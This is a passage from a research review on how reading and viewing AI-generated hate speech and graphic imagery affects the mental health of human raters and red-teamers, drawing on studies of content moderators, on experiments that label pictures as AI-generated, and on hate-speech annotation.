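The researchers describe this trauma as permanent, but their data don't establish that. The most distressed moderators may have been the ones who quit, so former moderators would score higher even if everyone improved after leaving. Unemployment may also contribute, since former moderators with another job scored about four points lower than those without one. To settle the question, a study would have to follow the same people from before they start the job until well after they leave. The longest follow-up in these studies, in Seattle, lasted three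 months.

### How far the findings apply to raters

Some researchers treat moderation and AI safety work as similar. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) define "content review work" as repeatedly classifying potentially harmful material without being able to intervene in the situation behind it. Their definition covers disturbing output from generative AI. Gauthier and colleagues warn that red-teamers could face risks like those they found in moderators. Neither paper measured the health of raters or red-teamers, so both rely on the similarity between the jobs.

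Content moderators and raters of AI-generated content have much in common when they work for the same employer. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe how Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya that moderated for Facebook, later used moderators to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. Low pay, insecure contracts or an expired work permit would probably harm raters as they do moderators, whether or not the material is AI-generated.

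Both jobs also involve repetition and time pressure, but the pace differs. Gonzalez and Matias cite moderators who had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, while the Gemini raters had 15 minutes for each response. Raters working at the slower pace see fewer disturbing items in a shift, but they have to read each one closely and sometimes write about it, so the slower pace could make the work either less or more distressing overall.

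Secrecy may be harder on raters than on content moderators. Spence, Harrison and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 moderators of child sexual abuse material for *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* and found that non-disclosure agreements left them unsure what they could tell friends and family. They talked to colleagues instead, who already knew what the material was like. A rater who works alone through a crowd platform may have no colleagues to talk to, and would then probably be worse off than a moderator who sees similar material as part of a team.

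Other differences should make rating less harmful. Moderators see real people being hurt, while generated content often has no victim, though knowing this may not protect raters. Raters also usually see milder material. About two thirds of the international moderators in the study by Gauthier and colleagues dealt with physical or sexual abuse of children, whereas many raters read only text, much of it harmless. This should lower raters' risk of PTSD in particular. The difference in risk shrinks when a developer selects the worst output for review or assigns hate speech to members of the group it attacks.

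Without a victim to help, raters also lose a source of motivation. One moderator told Spence, Harrison and colleagues that people last longer in the job if they can link it to saving a child. Most of the interviewees heard nothing more about the cases they had flagged, but at least some of their decisions could lead to a rescue or an arrest. In the first Spence survey, moderators who got feedback on how their work helped users were less distressed. Raters seldom learn what their scores were used for, so they should do worse in this respect.

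Time spent on distressing content varies more among raters than among moderators. The international moderators averaged three hours a day and the Seattle moderators nearly five. Someone who rates 50 images for a research study has far less exposure and should be at much lower risk. A full-time rater who works only on violent and sexual output may have as much exposure as a moderator or more. The AURA red-teamers had a median of 15 hours a week, close to the international moderators' average.

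Red-teamers could feel guilty about provoking harmful material, on top of any distress from the content itself, so studies of moderators may underestimate the harm to red-teamers. Because they provoke the material themselves, red-teamers could also have more control over what they see and when, which might help.

Given these differences, rates of PTSD among moderators are probably a poor estimate for people who rate text, and a better one for people who rate graphic images full time. Rates of depression and general distress may be more comparable, because they also depend on working conditions. But people who do ordinary data work also experience distress. In Seattle, eight of the 26 data labellers and support workers (31 per cent) scored above the depression cut-off, though they had no expectation of seeing disturbing material. Finding the same rate among raters of hateful output would therefore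 not show that the content had harmed them.

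## Does it help to know that a machine made it?

Knowing that a machine made the content may help a little, but the evidence is thin and mixed. People who think a disturbing photograph shows actors tend to report weaker emotions. However, describing pictures as AI-generated weakened reactions to smiles and sexual images but made no clear difference to reactions to angry faces or disaster scenes. These findings all come from short experiments with volunteers. No published experiment appears to have tested the question on working raters or content moderators.

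### Why it might help

Raters usually know that a generated picture of a stabbing has no victim, and they know that a model that generates an insult bears them no ill will. Both thoughts may create psychological distance, a sense that the material is separate from themselves and from real life.

*Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (Iosifyan and Wolfe, 2024) sets out a theory of why knowing that something is fictional might help. People watching a frightening film know that they are safe and don't need to act, which makes fear or sadness easier to bear. The opposing view is that imagined and real events engage the same mental processes and so produce similar emotions. In a 1983 experiment, for example, most people who read a story about meeting a snake reacted physically as if they had met a real one.

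Iosifyan and Wolfe's own four experiments suggest that mental distance helps. Participants first looked at unpleasant images and imagined either that they were witnessing the scenes or that they were watching them in a film. They all then saw different unpleasant images or videos, and those who had imagined a film reported weaker negative emotions and less desire to reduce them. Imagining that a bystander was watching had a similar but smaller effect, so part of the benefit may come from any kind of mental distancing. Raters may find it harder to distance themselves than a cinema audience does, because they have to study each item closely enough to classify it.

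In *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019) showed 48 neutral and 48 negative photographs to 33 people. The negative ones included mutilations, war scenes and car crashes. They told the participants that half the pictures were documentary or amateur photographs, and that the other half came from film sets and showed actors, make-up or computer graphics. The word "real" or "simulation" appeared before each picture, but a computer had assigned it at random.

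Participants found the "simulation" pictures less intense and less negative. They also sweated less and had a weaker late positive potential, a brain response that is usually stronger for emotional pictures. The experimenter had told them the study was about how people react when they know whether something is real, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though this is less likely to explain the sweating and brain activity. But the same researchers had found no difference in sweating in earlier experiments, so the effect on the body is less certain than the effect on what people report.

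### Experiments that described pictures as AI-generated

Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024), in *Real is the new sexy*, tested beliefs about AI directly, using mild sexual images that were all real photographs of models in underwear or swimwear. In the first study, 57 people rated 60 pictures for how arousing they were and how likely to be real. People found the pictures they believed were real more arousing, though the effect was fairly small (Cohen's d = 0.34).

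Arousal might also make a picture seem more real. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second study in which they told 108 people that 30 of the pictures were photographs and the other 30 were AI-generated. They report that the supposed photographs were more arousing (d = 0.43), but the averages in the paper's table show the opposite. The researchers may have swapped the labels in the table, but the contradiction makes the second study's result less reliable.

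Less arousal doesn't necessarily mean less distress, and a rater may still find a generated sexual image repellent. Knowing that AI made it could even make it more unpleasant. In a study of art, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, people who believed more strongly that AI had made an image liked it less and had a more negative emotional response to it. Another art study, *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, fits the distance argument better, since participants reported weaker emotion when they thought the artist was an AI (an average score of 3.17, compared with 4.09 for a supposed human artist).

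The evidence on negative material is less encouraging. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at smiling, neutral and angry faces. The word "real" or "fake" appeared before each face. The researchers told participants that "fake" meant AI-generated, but all the faces were photographs of real people. Participants rated each expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive).

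Smiles seemed slightly less positive when people thought they were fake, averaging 73.12 compared with 74.97 for supposedly real ones. People also took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate the smiles they thought were fake. Ratings of angry faces differed by only about half a point, which could easily be chance.

The brain recordings looked similar. Early responses to smiles differed from responses to neutral faces only when the smiles were labeled real. Angry faces produced the usual responses whether they were labeled real or fake. But when the researchers tested directly whether the label changed the brain's response to emotion, they found no significant effect, so this evidence is only suggestive.

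Eiserbeck and colleagues think people stay alert to a possible threat whatever its source, but discount a smile from someone who doesn't exist. They warn that flagging images as fake may not protect people from the images' negative impact. This is plausible, but participants rated the expression on the face, not their own feelings, and an angry face is much milder than most graphic imagery. With only 30 people, the study could also have missed a small effect.

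People's beliefs about where a face came from may affect their response more than its actual origin. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, some labeled and some not. Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces were equivalent, but they varied with the label. These responses mainly reflect attention and evaluation, so they don't show whether a label reduces distress.

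The largest experiments measured emotions directly. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three studies with 2,580 people in the United States. In the third, 1,494 people read a call for climate action. Some saw only the text, some also saw a realistic AI-generated picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, and some saw the text and picture with a label saying AI made the picture.

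The picture increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by almost the same amount whatever people believed about its origin. Compared with text alone, the increase, estimated by a statistical model based on seven-point scales, was 1.07 among people who took it for a photograph, 1.10 among those who suspected AI or were unsure, and 1.11 among those who saw the label. The first two groups formed their own beliefs, so they may have differed in other ways. But the researchers assigned the label at random, and it made almost no difference to these emotions. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a big protective effect, though it could have missed a small one.

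Learning that a picture of a flooded city is AI-generated does little to remove the reason for fear, because climate change is a real danger. It may help more with a picture of a murder, because the viewer then knows that nobody died. Hateful images are closer to the climate example, because the hatred they express exists outside the picture.

Realism had a clearer effect than the label. In their first two studies, Bünzli and Eppler compared realistic and schematic AI-generated pictures. The realistic pictures increased negative emotions by 1.05 in the first study and 0.93 in the second, compared with 0.69 and 0.38 for the schematic ones. If the same is true of graphic imagery, raters will find generated pictures harder to look at as image generators improve, even if they know the pictures are artificial.

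### Reactions when nobody mentions AI

Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, tested whether AI-generated pictures can provoke unpleasant emotions. They showed 109 people standard emotional pictures, including injuries and mutilation, and AI-generated versions of the same scenes, without saying where the pictures came from. Both sets produced the same pattern of emotions, and ratings of how unpleasant each picture was were closely correlated between the two sets (0.88).

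The AI-generated pictures had a weaker effect overall. Participants may have noticed that the pictures were artificial and felt more distant from them. A simpler explanation is that the pictures were less convincing or differed in content. They came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade. Both models are now old, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

*Beyond traditional stimuli* (Chiu, Sou and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI-generated images can provoke negative emotion. Its negative scenes included a car hitting a person and a fallen tree crushing an animal. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), 65 people rated the negative scenes 2.54 on average and neutral ones 5.81. A second study with new participants had similar results.

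The researchers did not systematically check whether participants knew that AI had made the images. Eleven people in the first study and 19 in the second said they had noticed. Their ratings looked similar to everyone else's, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically because the group was small and not every participant had been asked. The studies show that generated images can upset people, but provide little evidence about whether knowing their origin helps.

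The closest evidence from raters is in the comments that Wang and colleagues collected, which mention sadness 62 times and disgust 13 times, as well as fear. One rater said an image resembled a video game figurine and was "not as scary as the prompt sounds". Others found the distortions uncanny. Visible signs of AI can therefore make an image easier or harder to look at. The researchers did not show raters real photographs of the same things, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted more strongly to those.

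### Where the protection should fail

Knowing that a machine made an image should give raters the least emotional distance when the image shows a real, identifiable person. A fake sexual image of a classmate or a politician has a victim, even though the scene never happened. Marini and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, in which about 14 per cent reported deepfake-based abuse, such as someone sharing or threatening to share fake intimate images of them. A rater who recognises the person, or suspects that the person exists, can't take comfort in thinking that nobody was hurt.

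Knowing that a machine made something may also fail to distance raters from it when it resembles real abuse. Makowski and colleagues note that in earlier research, scenes with more personal relevance provoked stronger emotions whether people thought they were real or fictional. A generated assault could remind a rater of one she has experienced, or of real footage from a previous job as a moderator. Several of Wang's raters said that particular images could be traumatic for other people, such as women who had experienced sexual harassment or witnesses of the September 11 attacks.

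Knowing that a machine made an image can only help if the rater is sure of it. In *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, participants could not reliably tell generated faces from real ones. In Bünzli and Eppler's third study, 148 people took an unlabelled image for a photograph, even though the images looked somewhat stylised. On a project where every image comes from a model, a rater has little reason for doubt. But someone who also moderates users' posts may have to look closely at a killing to decide whether it is real before she can take any comfort from its being fake.

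Hate aimed at the rater's own group is a harder case because it is only partly true that nobody meant it. A model has no contempt for anyone, but it learned its slurs from text that people wrote, and the rater may hear the same words in the street. The prompt may also come from a person who did mean it, as when OpenAI's contractors read messages from real ChatGPT users. The rater may be relieved that a machine won't act on its insult, but the insult can still remind her that other people hold the same view. Eiserbeck and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to AI-generated text, but they tested only faces.

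Wang and colleagues' results give limited support to the idea that group membership matters. On a 0-to-4 scale of how harmful they personally found the images, Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70, while women averaged 0.98 and men 0.77. The researchers suspected that women and non-White raters were reacting to images of their own groups. But when they removed the images about gender and sex, or about race and nationality, the differences between groups barely changed, so seeing one's own group in an image doesn't seem to explain the differences. The raters were also judging harm, which may not reflect how distressed they felt.

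### Does a synthetic death count as trauma?

It is unsettled whether a generated image of a death can meet the DSM-5 rule on exposure at work. A literal reading excludes an invented killing. A broader reading would include it, because the rater repeatedly sees realistic violent death as part of her job. The case for counting an image is stronger if it recreates a real murder, and so shows details of an actual event, or if the rater believed it was a photograph when she saw it.

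The experiments can't answer this question because they measured immediate reactions rather than lasting symptoms. If the diagnostic criteria are read literally, a rater could have nightmares for months and still not qualify for the diagnosis because the pictures that caused them were artificial.

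## What does reading hate speech do to the people who rate it?

Reading hate speech seems to lower the mood of people it targets, at least for a while. Readers may also grow used to it, but people who read it to judge it show little sign of coming to agree with it. Most of this evidence comes from social media users and volunteers who read human-written text. The DeepMind and Anthropic surveys asked about harmful text in general, and nobody appears to have measured separately how AI-generated hate speech affects the people who rate it.

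### How words do harm

Raters have to understand a hateful sentence to be hurt by it, so the same text can hurt one rater and mean little to another. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) built a rating task around this difference in *Activating the Annotator*. Their 30 synthetic posts about immigration, religion and gender contained no slurs or threats. Each had to read as an ordinary opinion to an uninformed reader but plausibly have another meaning for someone from the group concerned. One machine-generated post in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) was about keeping "them" from coming here in the first place. A rater has to work out that "them" means Asian people to recognize the attack.

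Raters can't protect themselves by skimming, because their job is to find implied insults. If the harm comes from the meaning, changing the words might reduce it. *HateBuffer* (2025), a tool for content moderators, is based on this idea.

Hateful text could affect raters in four ways. They may feel attacked if they belong to the group it targets, start to feel the writer's emotion, grow numb, or come to accept the views in the text.

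### Feeling attacked

People can suffer from an attack on their group even when they aren't targeted personally, which researchers call vicarious victimisation. The broadest evidence comes from *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review of 55 studies from 1996 to 2021 by Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025). They separately analysed experiments, in which researchers control who sees the hate, and correlational studies, which relate people's existing exposure to how they feel.

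The table gives their main results on distress. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Type of study | Studies | People | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | Experimental | 2 | 187 | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 |
| Depressive symptoms | Correlational | 5 | 1,933 | 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.53 |
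| Anxiety about the content | Correlational | 3 | 1,067 | 0.20 | −0.06 to 0.45 |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | 3 | 1,809 | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 |
| Aversion to the content | Experimental | 2 | 239 | 0.03 | −1.22 to 1.28 |
| Aversion to the content | Correlational | 3 | 2,589 | −0.32 | −1.02 to 0.37 |

In two experiments, exposure to hate speech had a very large effect on depressive symptoms. One exposed Black Americans to hate against Black people, and the other, a thesis, exposed gay and heterosexual men to hate about sexual orientation. The result therefore fits the idea that hate speech hurts its targets most. But the samples were small, and the thesis experiment did not use random assignment. Experiments like these can show that people feel low after reading hate speech, but not that they develop a lasting depressive illness.

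The correlational effect is only a quarter as large. It is also unclear what causes what, since people who feel low may spend more time online or notice more hate there. The average age in these five samples ranged from 14 to 21, so they are a poor guide to adult raters. The link with depression was stronger in the three minority samples (0.33) than in the two general ones (0.18), but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

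Madriaza and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that hate speech does not make people feel more shock or disgust at the content. The interval for the experiments runs from a large decrease in these feelings to a large increase, so raters may well mind what they read.

Munir and colleagues came closer to studying the job itself. They recruited 104 raters through Prolific, half of whom had direct experience of the subject of their posts. The raters with direct experience found the posts more relevant to their own identity or experience than the other raters did (3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.97), but did not rate them as more harmful. The researchers did not measure distress, so the study does not show that reading hateful text hurts raters.

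### Catching the writer's emotion

Anger can spread from one person to another, so raters might become angrier by reading hateful text. The evidence for this is indirect. Madriaza and colleagues combined two studies of online comments and found that hateful comments tended to attract more hateful comments (d = 0.51, interval 0.03 to 0.98). The studies did not measure feelings or rule out other explanations, such as a news story that angered everyone at once.

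A survey of gamers, *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, suggests that people respond to hate speech in different ways. Players who had seen more of it were somewhat more likely to be toxic in return (a correlation of 0.22) or to join in (0.17). They were also somewhat more likely to support the victim (0.20) and to call out the speaker (0.21). If the speaker's anger did spread to players, some of them directed it back at the speaker. Raters can't respond as players can, because they can only choose a label. Nobody appears to have tested whether raters are still angry after work.

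### Growing numb

Some research that Madriaza and colleagues cite suggests that people who often see hate online become desensitised, feel less empathy and intervene less. The most relevant evidence for raters comes from *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,622 Germans and Americans did a task much like a moderator's.

In early 2019, each participant judged eight invented social media posts attacking women, Muslim immigrants or a political camp. The posts, which the researchers wrote without AI, ranged from mild generalisations to calls for killing. Participants scored each post for offensiveness and hatefulness, then chose what should happen to it and its sender, from nothing to a prison sentence.

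Participants rated the later posts as less hateful than the first one. Munzert and colleagues interpret this as desensitisation. However, participants were also more willing to delete the later posts, which is odd if they had stopped caring. A simpler explanation is that they had nothing to compare the first post with, and adjusted their use of the scale once they had seen worse. Either way, a rater's scores may drift during a session, which makes the data less reliable even if it does her no harm. An experiment with eight posts can't show how months of this work affect someone's feelings.

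### Coming to accept the views

Across eight experiments with 1,803 people, Madriaza and colleagues found that exposure to hate made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative (d = 0.41). Two correlational studies also linked exposure to more negative attitudes (0.32). However, the experimental effect falls to 0.19 and is no longer statistically significant when one study is removed. Correcting for possible unpublished studies makes the effect slightly negative (−0.11), although such corrections are unreliable with so few studies.

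Participants in those experiments mostly encountered hate speech as an audience for news, propaganda or social media posts, whereas raters read it to judge it. The third experiment by Munzert and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. The researchers asked all participants for their views on free speech and several controversial statements, and randomly assigned them to answer before or after judging the eight posts. Any difference between the two groups should therefore be due to the task.

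People who had already judged the posts were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that others should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. They were also 4 points less likely to support an internet without government censorship, but this result was borderline and came entirely from Germany. German participants were 5 points less likely to endorse an anti-Muslim statement after the task, while Americans showed no clear change.

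Judging hateful posts therefore made people's views slightly less hateful, if it changed them at all. The task may have reminded them that hate speech is a problem, or made them more careful about what they admitted to. All the effects were small (d below 0.25), and the researchers measured them straight after the task. They also point out that participants were judging the posts and were not the targets of them. The results are somewhat reassuring about raters' opinions, but the experiment did not measure mood and so provides no evidence about whether the task distressed them.

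### The 2024 review of hate speech annotators

In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) conclude that long exposure to hate speech harms annotators and researchers mentally and physically, but they offer no primary evidence. They announce a survey of both groups but report no results, and they explain in the limitations section that they had no ethics approval for interviews or surveys. Their only first-hand material is a remark that they found their own exposure challenging while building hate speech datasets.

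The rest of the case relies on research about other workers, including content moderators and therapists who treat trauma victims. Al Emadi and Zaghouani also argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators because they must read each item closely to label it. This is plausible, but their source is an article on a data-labelling company's website.

*GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, cites the review when explaining that repeated exposure can be a psychological burden. The review supports this claim with argument, not measurement. In a later paper, *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) reflects on twenty years of building language datasets. He counts labelling sensitive content without psychologically harming workers among the hardest problems he has met, but acknowledges that his lessons come mainly from experience and not from systematic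 data.

### Should members of a targeted group rate hate against it?

Developers want raters who understand the insults they read, and these are often the people the insults target. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concludes that targeted communities need representation when people label the data. Models that learn from majority votes misjudge language such as reclaimed slurs, and three attempts to correct this afterwards failed on disputed examples.

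Matching raters to the group a post is about changes the ratings, but not always towards more harm. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 Americans to rate machine-generated posts about eight groups, with three members of the group and three outsiders rating each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. When a post was about women or about Black, Jewish or LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. When it was about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. In the DeepMind exercise, by contrast, members found more breaches of the hate-speech rule than outsiders did.

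Using members' ratings also improved the resulting classifier slightly. A model trained on them was right 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for one trained on outsiders' ratings, a difference of about 19 posts in the test set of 669. But the researchers used members' ratings as the correct answers, which favours the model trained on those ratings.

Other findings suggest that group membership only roughly predicts how people rate hate speech. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, women rated posts only 3 points more hateful than men did on a 100-point scale, and the gap was not specific to posts about women. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports nearly identical average hate scores from white and non-white raters, but its scale adjusts for each rater's severity, which could hide a difference. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that comparing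 members with outsiders treats everyone in a community as if they reacted alike. If members disagree among themselves, a developer needs several of them to rate each item, so more people have to read abuse aimed at their own group.

One compromise would be to show members of the targeted group only the unclear cases. Members and outsiders agreed on nearly three quarters of the posts in *ModelCitizens*, and at least 83 per cent of participants in each country in the Munzert study called a demand to kill women very or extremely hateful. Members' ratings add little in cases as clear as that. But someone would first have to pick out the unclear cases, and outsiders may miss some without realising it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this arrangement would reduce distress.

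Language can further limit who is able to rate the content, which makes the work harder to share out. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, had to recruit and train native speakers because the usual crowd platforms had none available.

Paying raters more would acknowledge the burden but not remove it. Suvarna and colleagues paid at least $16 an hour for a session of under half an hour, and provided a content warning and a guide to mental health resources. They mention no extra pay for reading hate against one's own group. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers earned $15 an hour to label potentially toxic text for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, roughly 350 times as long as the session in the other study. The researchers sought separate ethics approval because of the mental health risks. Neither project tested whether pay affects harm,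 and higher pay could attract people who need the money but are likely to react badly.

Letting people decline to rate a text is cheaper, and Zaghouani recommends it. For *GENDIS*, the researchers warned raters about misogyny, transphobia and references to gender-based violence, and did not require anyone to disclose their own experiences. A right to decline is more useful if raters don't have to explain why they are declining. But it may also weaken the data, because if the raters who find a text most painful decline to rate it, the remaining ratings come from those it bothers less.

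Munir and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Before the rating task, 60 of their 104 raters talked to a chatbot about how the subject related to their own lives. The chatbot turned their answers into a short personal story they could consult while rating. These raters called 17.3 per cent of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5 per cent among those who weren't interviewed. Several people disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers say they did not press people who said little about sensitive subjects, though the chatbot's general rule was to ask for a concrete memory when a reply had fewer than 12 words.

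The interview had a larger effect on raters without direct experience of the subject. Afterwards they found the posts about as personally relevant as did experienced raters who had not done the interview. Using the interview might let developers rely less on members of the targeted group, but it would also spread the emotional effort to more people. Munir and colleagues argue that anyone who uses the method at scale should count that effort as a burden on workers.

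*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes a more radical option, replacing raters from the targeted group with language models that take on the personas of people from that group. This would spare human raters, but Munir and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas reproduced only a small part of the variation between human raters. Developers would still need members of the group to check the results.

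### What may be different about generated hate

The clearest difference is volume. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of hateful text from ten language models that covers 1,266 national, religious and ethnic groups. The collection contains 459 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 11 years of full-time work to read it all, and about six weeks to read a 1 per cent sample. This is evidence of how much hate models can produce when researchers deliberately draw it out, but it doesn't show how much any rater reads. In ordinary testing the share of hateful responses can be low, as the Microsoft study found.

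Models can also generate hate against groups that the prompt didn't mention. Magu and colleagues examined 190,599 texts generated by the model Mistral 7B. None of the starting prompts referred to mental illness, yet the model went on to generate attacks on people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and PTSD. A warning about racist or religious hate would not have prepared a rater for this, and comparing raters' identities with the group in the prompt would not have predicted who would feel attacked. A rater with PTSD could come across an attack on people with PTSD, though this risk is inferred from the texts because the researchers did not study anyone who read them.

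The texts came in series averaging about 12, and each text built on the one before, so a rater who worked through a series would read many variants of the same attack. We can only guess whether this is more wearing than reading 12 unrelated insults, or just duller.

Synthetic hate can be fluent, polite and free of slurs, and the *ModelCitizens* results show that raters disagree about machine-generated posts. A reasonable tone may make an insult more painful, because the insult sounds like something a neighbour might believe, or crude abuse may hurt more. None of these studies compared the effects of polite and crude hate.

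Finally, generated text has no author to blame. Gamers can call out a speaker, and participants in the Munzert experiment could choose to ban or fine one. A rater of generated text can't do any of these, which may leave her with anger she can't direct at anyone. No study has tested this.

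## How does hateful imagery differ from hateful text?

Nobody appears to have directly compared how hateful text and hateful imagery affect the people who rate them. Studies of other groups suggest that pictures affect people faster than words do and are more likely to come back as intrusive memories. But most of these studies used graphic imagery, and a hateful picture may not be graphic.

### Hatred without gore, and gore without hatred

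An image can be gory without being hateful, and hateful without being gory. A photograph of a car crash may express no view of the victims, while a swastika on a synagogue wall is hateful even though nobody in the picture is hurt. Developers often call both "harmful content", which makes it easy to assume that findings about one apply to the other.

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) report how often the two occur together. They had a language model rewrite news captions as prompts for five kinds of harm, then gave the prompts to five openly available image generators with the external safety filters off. Eight raters, who knew that all the images were AI-generated, scored 1,500 of them for every kind of harm, from none to extreme. The raters considered both how graphic each image was and whether it seemed intended to depict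 or promote the harm.

The table shows how often the images from each kind of prompt contained at least mildly hateful, violent or sexual content.

| Type of prompt | Hateful | Violent | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 34.1% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Gore | 4.4% | 89.2% | 7.6% |
| Self-harm | 2.4% | 71.9% | 5.6% |
| Sexual content | 8.8% | 16.8% | 47.6% |
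| Original news caption | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Hatred and violence rarely appeared in the same image. About one in seven images from hate prompts contained violence, and fewer than one in twenty images from gore prompts contained hate. Someone who rates hateful images may therefore see little gore, and studies of gore may not reliably predict how the work affects them.

Raters can see disturbing content outside their assigned category. Images from self-harm prompts showed violence about twice as often as they showed self-harm (71.9 per cent compared with 34.5 per cent), so a rater who agrees to work on self-harm is in practice also agreeing to look at gore.

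Raters also judged the gore more severe. They gave the top score for violence to 46.8 per cent of the images from gore prompts, and the top score for hate to 20.4 per cent of those from hate prompts. The instructions defined the top score as content very likely to distress a viewer, but the researchers did not ask the raters how they felt.

These rates come from deliberately provoking models without filters, so a rater testing a finished product would probably see lower rates. They also depend heavily on the model, as hate prompts produced hateful images 28 per cent of the time with one model and 70 per cent with another.

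Raters found hate speech harder to recognise than violence. Their agreement was 0.61 for hate speech and 0.85 for violence, where 1 is perfect. For example, they disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags, which might suggest hostility to outsiders. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

Automated tools had the same difficulty. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 69 per cent of the violent images but only 4 per cent of the hateful ones, partly because it had no category for hateful images. Amazon's caught 63 per cent of the violent images and 7 per cent of the hateful ones. If a developer used either tool to screen images for its raters, they would see far fewer violent images but still nearly all the hateful ones.

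### Memes

A meme can be hateful even if its picture and caption are each harmless. For example, putting a sentence about pest control under a photograph of a family in traditional dress can compare the family to vermin. The rater has to look at the picture, read the caption and connect the two.

Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *STEMTOX* that memes are hard even for human moderators to judge because their meaning often depends on sarcasm, coded language or cultural references. They collected 6,300 memes that people had posted on the website Imgflip. Twelve raters first separated toxic memes from normal ones, with three judging each meme, then sorted the toxic ones into hateful, dangerous or offensive. "Dangerous" meant that a meme might increase the risk of violence against someone.

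Users often gave hateful memes tags such as Hitler and 9/11, and dangerous memes tags such as suicide, death and cannibalism. Many hateful memes therefore seem to require the rater to know some history. The labels don't show how many hateful memes contained gore, because each meme received only one label and the researchers acknowledged that a hateful meme could also be violent.

Each rater judged about 1,575 memes in the first stage alone, at no more than 50 a day. The researchers did not report how this affected the raters. Memes might be harder on raters than plain text because they add a picture that may stick in the memory, or easier because many are jokes. Some raters in the study by Wang and colleagues found AI-generated images funny even when the images contained stereotypes or distortions.

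### Why pictures are hard to avoid

*HateBuffer* points out that disturbing pictures have an immediate sensory impact that hateful text does not. Readers can stop partway through a sentence when they see where it is going, but anyone who opens a picture of a severed limb sees it before they can decide whether to look.

People can also see pictures that someone else opened. Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, interviewed 22 staff of an English police force who had viewed abuse images and other distressing evidence. One technician saw such material every time they left their room, because a colleague nearby was reviewing a suspect's computer on a very large screen. A page of text on that screen would have been much easier to ignore.

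If graphic pictures affect people as soon as they see them, having to judge the pictures should add little harm. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* reports three moderation simulations that support this, the first two with more than 200 volunteers each. Making decisions about what the images showed did not increase intrusions, anxiety or negative affect.

This result may not apply to hateful imagery, where a rater often discovers the attack by judging the content. Most people recognise a swastika at once, so it can probably offend as quickly as a picture of a wound can shock. A rater may feel nothing about an obscure symbol or a coded meme until she works out what it means, much as with coded text.

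*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which moving versions of emotional images provoked stronger feelings and more physical arousal than still ones. Image size also affected people's emotional response. Some of the police staff viewed images as thumbnails, muted the sound or watched only short parts of a video to try to reduce their reactions, but they could not always do so because some evidence needed close examination.

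### Why pictures come back

Psychologists study intrusive memories by showing healthy volunteers a distressing film and asking them to record each intrusive memory of it in a diary. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports an average of about five or six in the week after the film, across 16 studies with 458 people. Most participants had at least one.

In *Qualitative analysis of hotspots and intrusive memories after viewing an aversive film* (Singh, Garate and colleagues, 2022), people watched 11 minutes of news and documentary footage about illness and death in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 37 people in the control group had an average of 8.2 intrusive memories each over the next week, but half had four or fewer, eight had none and one had 46. Of the intrusive memories, 97.6 per cent were visual and 17.9 per cent included sound. People mentioned an emotion in only 2.7 per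 cent. They mostly remembered a scene, such as patients lying in a hospital corridor, rather than what they had felt or thought about it.

The diary instructions partly explain why so few intrusions were verbal. Singh and colleagues told participants to record images and other sensory impressions, and to leave out verbal thoughts about the film. They also asked participants to immerse themselves in the footage and imagine being there, which a rater would have good reason not to do.

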